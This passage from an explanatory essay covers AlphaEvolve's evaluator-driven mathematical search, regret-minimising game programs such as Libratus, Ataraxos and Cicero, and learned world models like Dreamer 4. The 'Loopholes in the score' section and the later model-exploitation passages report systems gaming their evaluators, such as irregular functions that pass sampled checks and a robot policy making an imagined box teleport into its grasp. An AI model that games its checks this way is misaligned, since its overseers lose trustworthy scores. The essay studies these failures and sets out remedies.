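| What the language model rewrites | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score one attempt | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or specialised chips |
| Attempts needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a better language model | None | Better results |
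| Scores | One | Several at once |

The two middle rows matter most for the sceptical argument. A million attempts at 20 minutes each would take 38 years of processor time, so FunSearch's tasks had to be quick to score. AlphaEvolve cut the number of attempts by a factor of roughly a thousand, apparently largely because better language models waste fewer of them. This makes it practical to use scores that take hours, but not scores that take months, unless someone can run a great many trials in parallel.

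AlphaEvolve can also use one slow, compute-heavy call to the language model to start a fast search through perhaps millions of candidates. In what the researchers call search mode, the language model writes a program that searches for good solutions and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best one so far. The program's score is the score of the best solution it finds. This works only if scoring a candidate takes little compute, because the program has to do it at every step.

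### One problem through the loop

The researchers ran many of their tests on a problem about the sum of two random numbers drawn independently from the same distribution over an interval of length ½. The problem is to find how low the highest point of the sum's distribution can be if the original distribution can be chosen freely.

If the shape consists of n blocks of equal width with heights a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the height of that peak is

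2n × (largest value over k of Σ aᵢaⱼ with i + j = k) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)²

This is the score, and lower is better. Two blocks of equal height score 2, blocks of heights 2 and 1 score 1.78, and blocks of heights 8, 4 and 3 score 1.71. Mathematicians once conjectured that the best possible score was π/2, about 1.571, which a smooth curve achieves, but a shape with only ten blocks scores lower. Before AlphaEvolve, the best shape scored 1.50992.

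In AlphaEvolve's version of the task, each program receives the best shape so far and has a fixed time to find a better one. The researchers' prompt described a method from earlier papers for choosing which way to adjust the heights. AlphaEvolve developed variations on it, and its successive best shapes scored 1.5053, 1.5040 and 1.5032. These shapes are jagged and follow no obvious pattern, which may be why conventional methods had missed them. The mathematician Damek Davis later tried various other optimisation methods and could not do better.

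For this easy-to-score problem, the cheapest way to beat the old record was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, and on a harder problem it never reached the best constructions.

The evaluator can score only the shapes AlphaEvolve submits. A shape that scores 1.5032 proves that the true minimum is at most 1.5032, and anyone can check this by recomputing the score, but it doesn't show whether another shape scores lower. Proving that no shape scores below a given value requires an argument that covers every possible shape, and the best such argument proves only that the minimum is at least 1.28. AlphaEvolve could therefore usually work on only one of the two bounds in each problem.

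### Sixty-seven problems

The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature and published the failures along with the successes. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell well short of it in some.

| Problem | Best known result | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balls that can touch a central ball of the same size in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
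| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes (less is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| A measure of how much larger than their sums the differences of two sets can be (more is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 |
| Energy of 306 electrons on a sphere (less is better) | 43,862.5698 | The same |
| Hardy–Littlewood constant, whose exact value mathematicians know (more is better) | 1.5675 | 1.5080 |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s that stays balanced within 2 at every regular spacing | 1,160 | 200 alone, 380 with a hint |

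Some of the records have since been beaten. After AlphaEvolve raised the figure in the table's third row to 1.1584, mathematicians using methods closer to the older ones raised it to 1.1731. The AlphaEvolve researchers say it is best at finding things that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes too long to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new and deep idea.

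The form of the score made a large difference. In one problem the aim is to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. The obvious score, the number of touching pairs, gives the search no direction because it doesn't change until two cylinders meet. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. For the balls in 11 dimensions, the researchers fixed the number of balls and added up how far they overlapped, so that the total shrank smoothly towards zero as the arrangement improved. Computer arithmetic rarely reaches exactly zero, so they accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a separate mathematical result to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Partial credit was not always enough. The score for the sequences of +1s and −1s also had a fractional part for near misses, but AlphaEvolve got only a third of the way to the optimum.

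Advice from people helped even more consistently. AlphaEvolve failed to beat the old record on a problem about sets of whole numbers until the researchers gave it code for a known construction, and then it improved the record from 2.6571 to 2.6390. In another experiment it searched for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid that, for every point of the grid, contains almost all of some line through that point. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre ones. When the researchers told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually several that matched the target. Users who were experts in the subject always got much better results than those who were not.

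Sometimes the scores revealed a mistake by the researchers. In a problem about polynomials, they believed they knew the exact boundary of a certain region and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it, but the scores showed a slightly larger region. The researchers had overlooked the effect of one of their own conditions, that the roots add up to zero. Another mathematician has since proved their revised conjecture.

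### Loopholes in the score

The researchers also ran into what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. It happened in the first problem they tried, which asks how large a certain ratio of integrals can be. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals by sampling the function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always eventually produced a highly irregular function that behaved well at the sampled points and badly between them, and so received an impossibly high score.

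Suppose a function must never be negative for x ≥ 0, but the evaluator checks this only at whole numbers. The function (x − 3)(x − 4) passes because it is zero at 3 and 4 and positive at every other whole number, yet its value at x = 3.5 is −0.25. A finer grid makes the permitted dip smaller but does not remove it. For example, (x − 3.4)(x − 3.5) passes a check at every tenth. If a dip improves the score, a search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to find one, even without any intent to deceive. In other cases, AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up.

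In the integral problem, the cheating was easy to notice because mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. Few tasks outside mathematics have a proven upper bound, and without one an inflated score looks the same as a real improvement.

The team found several remedies. One is to restrict submissions to things the evaluator can score exactly. The problem about sums therefore used blocks of equal width, for which the formula above gives the true peak and leaves no gaps between sample points. Another is exact arithmetic. For a problem about the last point at which a function changes sign, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that rounds its numbers with a slower one that uses exact fractions. A third is to use a coarse check during the search and a finer one on the final result. All three depend on having a stricter check, which is nearly always available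 in mathematics.

An evaluator can also be correct and still reward useless solutions. In a search for a counterexample to a conjecture about graphs, constant functions scored almost as well as a real counterexample would, because they satisfy the conjecture with exact equality. The researchers added a penalty for functions close to constant but still found no counterexample, which is at best weak evidence for the conjecture.

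### What people still supply

In all three systems, people did a good deal of the work before the search began, and some of it afterwards:

- They chose the problems. Part of this is already automatic, since a literature search based on Gemini suggested one of the 67.
- They wrote the evaluators and repaired them when AlphaEvolve found a loophole. Preparing a mathematical problem usually took up to a few hours, far less than the months reported by AlphaEvolve users in other fields, probably because the mathematical literature had already stated most of these goals as numbers.
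- They translated the Olympiad problems into Lean.
- They gave advice, and interpreted what came out.

Combining these systems can automate some of the checking. AlphaEvolve found a construction for three-dimensional Kakeya sets (sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction) that worked for infinitely many grid sizes, but its evaluator could confirm this only for the sizes it tried. Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system, then derived a formula for the set's size, with a proof, and the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases. Finally, AlphaProof turned the argument into a proof that Lean accepted.

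The pipeline failed in four dimensions because the proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians checked that proof and the five-dimensional one by hand.

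## Hidden information and human opponents

In chess both players see the whole board, so AlphaZero's search can look for a good move without knowing how the game reached the current position. Poker players hide their cards. In Stratego, a board wargame in which each side tries to capture the other's flag, players hide the identities of all 40 of their pieces. These games have rules as exact as those of chess, and a program can rerun the games at will, but ordinary tree search fails in them. Without studying human play, researchers have largely solved this problem for games between two opponents. For games with more players or shared interests, they also needed a model of how people behave.

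### Why hidden information breaks tree search

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors played in turns. The first player writes down a choice and covers it, then the second player chooses. The second player's best reply depends on how likely each option seems to be the covered one, and the value of the covered choice depends on the reply.

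| Second player's belief (rock, paper, scissors) | Best reply | First player's result with rock, paper, scissors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | Rock | 0, +1, −1 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | Paper | −1, 0, +1 |
| One third each | Any | Depends on the reply |

A covered "paper" wins a point in the top row and only draws in the row below, even though the position is the same in both. A search that stores one number for each position therefore cannot store a correct one. It has to track what each player believes, and those beliefs depend on how the players would have acted earlier with other cards or pieces.

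Ordinary tree search also ends by choosing one best move. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice loses to an opponent who expects it, and the only safe strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability.

### Learning from regret

Most successful poker programs find such strategies by minimising regret. The regret for an action is the total reward it would have earned in every round so far, minus the total the player actually earned. A method called regret matching plays each action in proportion to its regret and ignores actions whose regret is negative:

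π(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b), where R⁺ = max(R, 0)

The sum runs over all the actions. If no regret is positive, the player chooses at random.

Suppose a player starts at random and the opponent plays rock. Rock would have scored 0, paper 1 and scissors −1. The player's average reward was 0, so these are also the regrets. The player switches to paper, but the opponent now plays scissors and the player loses a point. Rock would have won a point and scissors would have drawn, so the regrets rise by 2 for rock, 0 for paper and 1 for scissors. The totals are now 2, 1 and 0, so the player next chooses rock two thirds of the time and paper one third.

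The strategy keeps changing in this way, but if both players use regret matching, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing alone. Schmid's bounds imply that after 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, neither player could gain more than about 0.07 points a round by switching strategies. Halving that limit takes four times as many rounds.

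Poker involves a sequence of decisions. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs regret matching separately at each information set, which consists of everything a player knows at the moment of decision, such as the player's own cards and the betting so far. After each pass through the game, CFR updates the regret for every action a at every information set I:

R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + q(I, a) − v(I)

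Here q(I, a), the counterfactual value of action a, is the sum of the action's results against every hand the opponent might hold, each weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's play would lead to this point. The weights leave out the probability that the player's own strategy would lead there, so the program keeps learning about situations it currently avoids. v(I) is the average of q(I, a) over the actions, weighted by the current strategy.

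For example, in a game with a king, a queen and a jack, each player puts one coin in the pot and may bet one more. A player holds the queen and faces a bet from an opponent who always bets with the king and bluffs half the time with the jack. The weights are then 0.5 for the king and 0.25 for the jack. Calling loses two coins to the king and wins two from the jack, so its counterfactual value is −0.5. Folding loses one coin either way, so its value is −0.75. If the player has been calling half the time, v is −0.625, so the regret for calling rises by 0.125 and the regret for folding falls by the same amount.

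The player therefore calls more often, which makes bluffing less profitable, and the opponent's regrets lower the bluffing rate. Once the opponent bluffs with fewer than one jack in three, folding the queen becomes the better choice. Without any data about how people bluff, the players' average strategies settle where neither gains by changing and the opponent bluffs with one jack in three.

A variant called CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after each update. In 2015 researchers used it to essentially solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this game has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states and was the first non-trivial, competitively played game with hidden information to be essentially solved. CFR+ often converges much faster than its theoretical guarantee, and Schmid writes that nobody really knows why.

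### Searching over beliefs

In no-limit poker a player can bet any amount, so a single decision may have almost 20,000 legal actions. The game is too large to solve in full beforehand, so the best programs also search during play. The obvious approach is to work out each side's beliefs from the strategy so far and then solve the rest of the hand as a separate game.

Schmid shows that this fails even in rock-paper-scissors. If a solver assumes that the first player's strategy is fixed and uniformly random, every reply is equally good, so the solver may return "always rock". The first player can then switch to paper and win every time.

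The remedy is to record the value the opponent could expect with each possible hidden hand under the earlier strategy, and to accept a new strategy only if it gives the opponent no more than that with any hand. In rock-paper-scissors, the recorded value is 0 for each of rock, paper and scissors. "Always rock" would give the first player 0, 1 and −1 respectively, so the solver rejects it because the value for paper exceeds 0. In practice, the program builds this condition into the game it solves by letting the opponent choose, for each hand, between taking the recorded value and playing on.

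Schmid helped build DeepStack, a poker program that repeats this procedure at each decision. It looks a limited distance ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond that point. AlphaZero's network returns one value for a position, while DeepStack's networks take the probability of every hand either player might hold and return a value for each hand. This is practical in Texas hold'em, where a player has one of 1,326 possible hands. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the computation these methods need grows with the amount of hidden information, and Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

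### What an equilibrium guarantees

Two-player poker and Stratego are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For such games, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that an equilibrium strategy also has the best possible worst case. A player who follows one and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average to any opponent, even one who has studied the strategy for years. A program that approximates an equilibrium therefore needs no model of human opponents and can learn entirely by self-play.

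The guarantee is only against losing, so a strategy that has it may win less than it could. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each option a third of the time breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, whereas a program that modelled this opponent would win every round.

It also applies only to the equilibrium itself. Go is a two-player zero-sum game too, and KataGo, which trained by self-play, still lost to much weaker programs that had learned to exploit its weaknesses. Measuring exactly how much an opponent could win against a strategy requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible for games of this size. The evidence for large games therefore comes mostly from matches.

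### Poker, StarCraft and Stratego

The margins below for poker are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

| Program | Game | Opponents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepStack (2016) | Two-player no-limit hold'em | 33 players from 17 countries, 44,852 hands | +486 |
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Four top specialists, 120,000 hands | +147 |
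| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit hold'em | 13 professionals, five at a time, 10,000 hands | +48 |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | Ranked online players, 50 games | 42 wins |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | Four-time world champion, 20 games | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |
| Agent for Generals.io (2026) | Real-time strategy | The two strongest human players | 189–67 and 32–18 |

The poker margins can't be used to rank the programs because the opponents differed. DeepStack's opponents came through a poker federation, and only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. Libratus faced four of the best specialists in the two-player game.

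*Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a program with three parts. The first computes a strategy in advance for a simplified version of the game, called a blueprint. The second solves the rest of the game in finer detail during a hand, with safeguards against the error that produced "always rock". The third extends the blueprint during the match, using the professionals' bets to decide where more computation is worthwhile. Tuomas Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University that these techniques used no human data and were not specific to poker. Libratus also made bets much larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

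AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating recorded human games. It then trained against a growing league of versions of itself, some of which specialised in finding weaknesses. Throughout, its training penalised departures from the human style of play, which kept it from forgetting strategies that self-play would rarely discover. In 2019 DeepMind reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official ladder. That is well above expert level, but it isn't evidence that AlphaStar could beat the very best players.

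DeepNash, by contrast, learned Stratego from scratch. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave up search because of the amount of hidden information. The difficulty with plain self-play is that it can go round in circles, as when a player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back. DeepNash reduces this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each action:

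η × log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

The penalty grows as the program's strategy π makes an action more likely than a reference strategy π_ref does, and η sets its strength. The opponent's penalty enters with the opposite sign, so the game remains zero-sum. With the penalty in place, learning settles at a fixed point. The program then makes that point its new reference and repeats the process. In theory, the sequence of fixed points converges to an equilibrium. DeepNash finished its test on the Gravon games site in third place, which is expert but not superhuman.

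Ataraxos, the 2025 successor, surpassed the best human players and used search again. Sokota and colleagues trained it by self-play, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and reducing both later. They also trained a belief network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, using data from self-play, where the program's own records show what those pieces are.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to draw plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It plays out the candidate moves in those arrangements for up to 40 turns, estimates the value of the positions reached and averages the estimates for each move. It then updates its strategy once more, much as in training but only for that decision, and samples a move from the updated strategy. With 1,000 playouts, this took about 1.26 seconds a move.

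The human opponent was Pim Niemeijer, who has won more world championships than any other active player. The researchers spread the games over three weeks, paid him for wins and draws, and told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so that he could look for weaknesses. He won once. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. These are strong results for a program whose search assumes the opponent plays as it does, but one person looking for weaknesses over 20 games is a less demanding test than the trained attackers that beat KataGo.

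Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, roughly a five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepNash. The main training run took a week on 16 graphics chips and covered 163 million games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) got a similar result in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a game of armies moving on a partly hidden map. They trained an agent for seven days on four graphics chips, with winning or losing as its only reward. It then topped all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. In two-player games with exact rules, hidden information no longer stops self-play from reaching superhuman strength, even on a university budget.

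### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee fails once a game has more than two players or lets both players gain or lose together. Schmid illustrates this with two drivers who meet at a crossroads and can each stop or go. Stopping earns nothing, going while the other driver stops earns a little, and a crash costs both drivers a great deal. "I go and you stop" is an equilibrium, and so is "you go and I stop". If each driver follows the equilibrium in which he goes, they crash, even though each has played his part of an equilibrium correctly.

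In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can follow different equilibria without harm, because any equilibrium strategy is safe against any other. In other games, a program's strategy has to fit the equilibrium its partners expect, which self-play cannot identify. Copies of one program easily converge on a convention that nobody else follows. With three or more players, two can also cooperate against a third. An equilibrium strategy may not protect the third player, because an equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who changes strategy alone.

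Six-player poker has these problems in theory, but they mattered little in practice. Pluribus computed its blueprint by self-play, then improved it by searching during each hand, and it did not adapt to its opponents. It beat professionals in two formats. Carnegie Mellon University reports that, in games not shown in the table, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. The margin in the table is just under two standard errors above zero, so it is less certain than Libratus's. Poker probably suits this approach because players are not allowed to team up and often fold early, which leaves two players competing for the pot.

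The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide 100 coins and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about coins accepts any positive offer, so in the standard equilibrium the proposer offers 1 coin and keeps 99. Two copies of a self-play program could easily settle on this split.

Suppose, for illustration, that people accept an offer of 1 coin 10% of the time and an offer of 40 coins 95% of the time. The expected gain is 0.10 × 99 = 9.9 coins from offering 1 and 0.95 × 60 = 57 coins from offering 40. A program that plays the standard equilibrium offers 1 coin, so it earns about a sixth of what it would by offering 40. A more accurate search would not help, because the program already solves its version of the game correctly. It lacks the acceptance rates, which it can learn only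 from people.

### Human-regularised play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to make much progress, because a unit usually needs another unit's support to dislodge an enemy. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. The version without negotiation is called no-press Diplomacy.

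Meta's researchers first tried training a Diplomacy program by self-play from scratch. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with that of programs trained on human play. The researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria and that self-play may settle on one that people do not use.

Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the search but changed what it maximises. They first trained a network to imitate recorded human games, which gives a human policy τ. The search then chooses a policy π to maximise

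expected utility − λ × KL(π‖τ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions that π chooses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that people seldom take. λ sets how strongly departures from human play are penalized. If the utilities are fixed, the best policy is proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the utility of action a. The penalty has the same form as DeepNash's, but its reference is human play, whereas DeepNash used its own earlier strategy.

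The search applies this formula to all the players, so the other players' predicted moves stay close to human ones, and the program plans against those moves. The table below uses the ultimatum game to show why this matters. The responder starts from the invented human acceptance rates above and then maximises coins minus the penalty.

| λ, in coins | Responder accepts an offer of 1 | Proposer's gain from offering 1 | Proposer's gain from offering 40 |
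| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large (pure imitation) | 10% | 9.9 | 57 |
| 10 | 11% | 10.8 | 59.9 |
| 1 | 23% | 23.0 | 60 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 99.0 | 60 |

With λ at 1 or more, the modelled responder still rejects most low offers, and the proposer learns to offer 40. With λ at 0.1, the responder considers only the coins, and the proposer goes back to offering 1, which real people would reject. The right λ therefore depends partly on how people behave, which self-play cannot determine. Bakhtin and colleagues used a range of values because players differ in how closely they calculate.

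In a no-press Diplomacy tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Meta's Cicero (2022) added negotiation. It used this kind of search to predict what each player would do, given the conversation so far, and to choose its own plan. A language model trained on about 40,000 recorded games with messages then wrote messages to fit the plan, and other networks filtered out poor ones. In 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available points, while the other players averaged 12.4%. An even split among a game's seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

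The score reflects both Cicero's messages and its tactics, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive the program was. It does show that a program can plan successfully while negotiating with people in ordinary language, even with an inexact model of them. The search did the planning, using the exact rules of Diplomacy, and the language model made the program's intentions understandable to the other players.

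### Exact rules and modelled people

These games weaken one of Timothy B. Lee's objections, that simulating a conflict requires simulating the minds of the people in it. In a purely adversarial game the program doesn't need to do this, because a good approximation of an equilibrium does well whatever the opponent is thinking. In games where the players' interests overlap, a policy learned from records of human play was good enough to plan with. The strong form of the sceptical argument is therefore wrong about the part of the simulator that represents other people.

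Everything else in these simulators was exact. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion steps, which was feasible because its simulator was built to run about 10 million steps a second. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

Hidden information is also easier to handle in a game than in a war. A Stratego player does not know where the enemy's marshal is but does know that the enemy has exactly one, and the belief network was trained on games in which the true arrangement was recorded. A commander has no list of the secret weapons that worry Lee, and the enemy's true positions may become known only years later, or never.

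Few real conflicts are purely adversarial. Two companies in a price war can both lose money, and two armies can both gain from a truce, so most strategic problems resemble Diplomacy more than Stratego. For those problems, a program needs records of how people behave in the same kind of situation. Diplomacy players had left tens of thousands of complete games online, with every order and many of the messages, but hardly any war or merger has produced a record like that.

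## Learned models of the world in place of simulators

Researchers can also use records of past behaviour to build the simulator. They train a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, on these records, and a policy can then train on the model's predictions instead of in the real environment. MuZero learned the rules of its games in a similar way but still played the real games throughout training. In some newer systems, the policy improves without interacting with the real environment. How well these systems work depends on how fast the model's errors add up and whether the policy learns to exploit them.

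### Training inside a learned Minecraft

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The recordings contain video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions, at 20 frames a second. The task was to obtain a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions because they first have to gather materials and make a series of tools.

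Training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict video. One network compresses each frame into a block of numbers. Another receives the earlier frames and actions, along with a noisy version of the next frame, and learns to remove the noise. After training, it can start from pure noise and generate a new frame in four passes.
2. The team added a policy and a reward model. The policy learned to imitate the recorded players. The reward model learned to recognise when a player had completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe, using events logged in the recordings.
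3. The policy trained by reinforcement learning on imagined play, with the world model held fixed. Each imagined run starts from a recorded scene. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the frames that follow and the reward model scores them. A value estimate covers rewards beyond the end of the run. Actions that turn out better than the value estimate predicted become more probable, and a penalty keeps the policy close to human play, as in the Diplomacy programs.

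Dreamer 4's policy trained with a learned simulator and a learned reward, and the team used Minecraft itself only for testing. In 1,000 one-hour test games in new worlds, the policy made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. A policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated recorded gameplay made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Training in the learned simulator improved on imitation most for the hardest items.

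Live play still gives better results. The previous version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), obtained diamonds in every training run without human recordings, but it took up to 100 million steps in the real game, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's world model directly by asking a person to play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model. In that earlier model, placing a few blocks often made a large structure appear, even though the player had not built it. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change into other objects.

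Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a more general interactive video model, trained on many kinds of real video and games. In September 2025, Hafner and colleagues judged that such models could produce varied scenes and simple interactions but still struggled with the exact physics of objects and often needed many graphics chips to run one scene. Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button, too few controls for Minecraft, so the team could not compare it with Dreamer 4 on the same tasks.

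### Language models that imitate software

A language model can simulate a computer by reading a command and writing the output the computer would return. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained two such models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines, websites and Android phones. The models learned to predict the next output from the starting conditions, the history and the latest action.

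Predicting the output is hard because much of a computer's state is invisible. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file may print nothing yet change the result of later commands. The Qwen team tested its models on 2,170 steps from real sessions and used another language model to compare each prediction with the real output. The larger model averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4's 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on web search, where the right output depends on facts that no model can work out from the history.

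The team then used the larger model as a training environment for AI agents and tested the agents in real environments.

| Test of the trained agent | Before | Trained in simulation | Trained in simulation with added instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday office and computer tasks (Claw-Eval) | 65.4 | 69.7 | – |
| Tasks across 32 applications (Tool Decathlon) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| Multi-step tool use (MCPMark) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
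| Collecting facts from the web (WideSearch) | 34.0 | – | 50.3 |

The instructions told the simulator about the hidden state, such as the contents of a database, and asked it to create difficulties, such as errors or incomplete results. On Tool Decathlon, simulated training did not help without these instructions. In the Claw-Eval experiment, replacing the specially trained simulator with a general Qwen model cut the gain from 4.3 points to 1.3.

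The WideSearch result is the most surprising, since the world model was worst at imitating search. The team had the model invent fictional worlds, with their own companies and statistics, so that the agent could not answer from memory. An agent trained in these worlds scored 50.3, while one trained with a live search engine scored 45.6 over the same early stretch of training. The team told the simulator to leave full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent learned to open more pages. The agent with live results learned to open fewer, because real summaries often contained enough information. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of a well-designed exercise than for the value of imitation, and a trainer could presumably hide parts of real search results too.

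These are the developer's own results. The team stored the facts of the fictional worlds in a database and computed the right answers from it, so an exact answer key remained after a learned model replaced the simulator.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a probability of 0.999 per step, the chance is about 90%. Over the 24,000 actions that lead to a diamond in Minecraft, a model that is right 99.99% of the time would get every step right about 9% of the time.

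One wrong step need not ruin a prediction, so planners care more about the error in the value, the total reward they expect from a policy. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits this error. Suppose each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the true probability. If the model and the world start in the same situation, then after t steps their probabilities differ by at most tε, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves. The expected reward at step t is therefore wrong by at most tε. Adding this up over H steps gives

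error in predicted value ≤ ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) ≈ ½ × ε × H²

The error in the predicted total reward grows in proportion to the one-step error ε and roughly to the square of the number of steps H. Slightly wrong reward predictions add an error that grows only in proportion to H. If the only reward comes at the end, as in chess, the error is at most Hε because it does not accumulate across rewards.

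| One-step error ε | Steps H | Chance that every step is right | Largest value error, as a share of the maximum total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10 | 90% | 5.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 50.5% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 90% | 5.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% | 50.1% |

By the simulation lemma, a plan ten times longer needs a model ten times more accurate to keep the same worst-case relative error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a smaller maximum error than the lemma gives. Actual errors can be much smaller, as MuZero's were when its overestimates and underestimates cancelled.

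The lemma can also be too optimistic in practice, because it assumes that ε holds wherever the policy goes. Researchers usually measure a model's error on recorded data, and a policy that behaves differently from the people or programs recorded will reach situations where the error is larger. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma with an extra term for this difference in behaviour. The difference tends to grow during training, because training changes the policy.

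### When the policy finds the model's mistakes

Optimisation also pushes a policy towards places where the model overestimates the policy's performance. If 1,000 plans are all worth exactly 50 points, and the model's estimates have random errors of typically about 5 points either way, the estimates will be right on average, but the highest will be about 66. With a million plans, the highest will be about 74. The chosen plan is still worth 50, so a wider search increases the overestimate without finding a better plan.

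A policy trained in a learned world model can exploit errors in the model's predictions, a problem called model exploitation. AlphaEvolve similarly exploited loopholes in its evaluators, but those flaws were in the score rather than in the predicted events. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot learning to pick up a box inside a world model. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the imagined box teleport into its grasp. In another imagined run, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

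*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that some such pair is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, though training will not necessarily find a harmful pair. For a looser definition of exploitation, the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation does not occur.

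One remedy is to keep imagined runs short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each run from a real recorded situation and used the model to predict only a few steps. Their method needed less real data than earlier methods with learned models, and its final performance matched that of the best methods without one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical versions train on roughly 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one. With such short runs, the policy has to rely on the value estimate for the distant consequences of an action, and the real recordings must already include situations close to the ones that matter. If a decision's main effects appear ten years later, a few steps of prediction may miss them entirely.

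Another remedy is to train several models on the same data and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever they disagree:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

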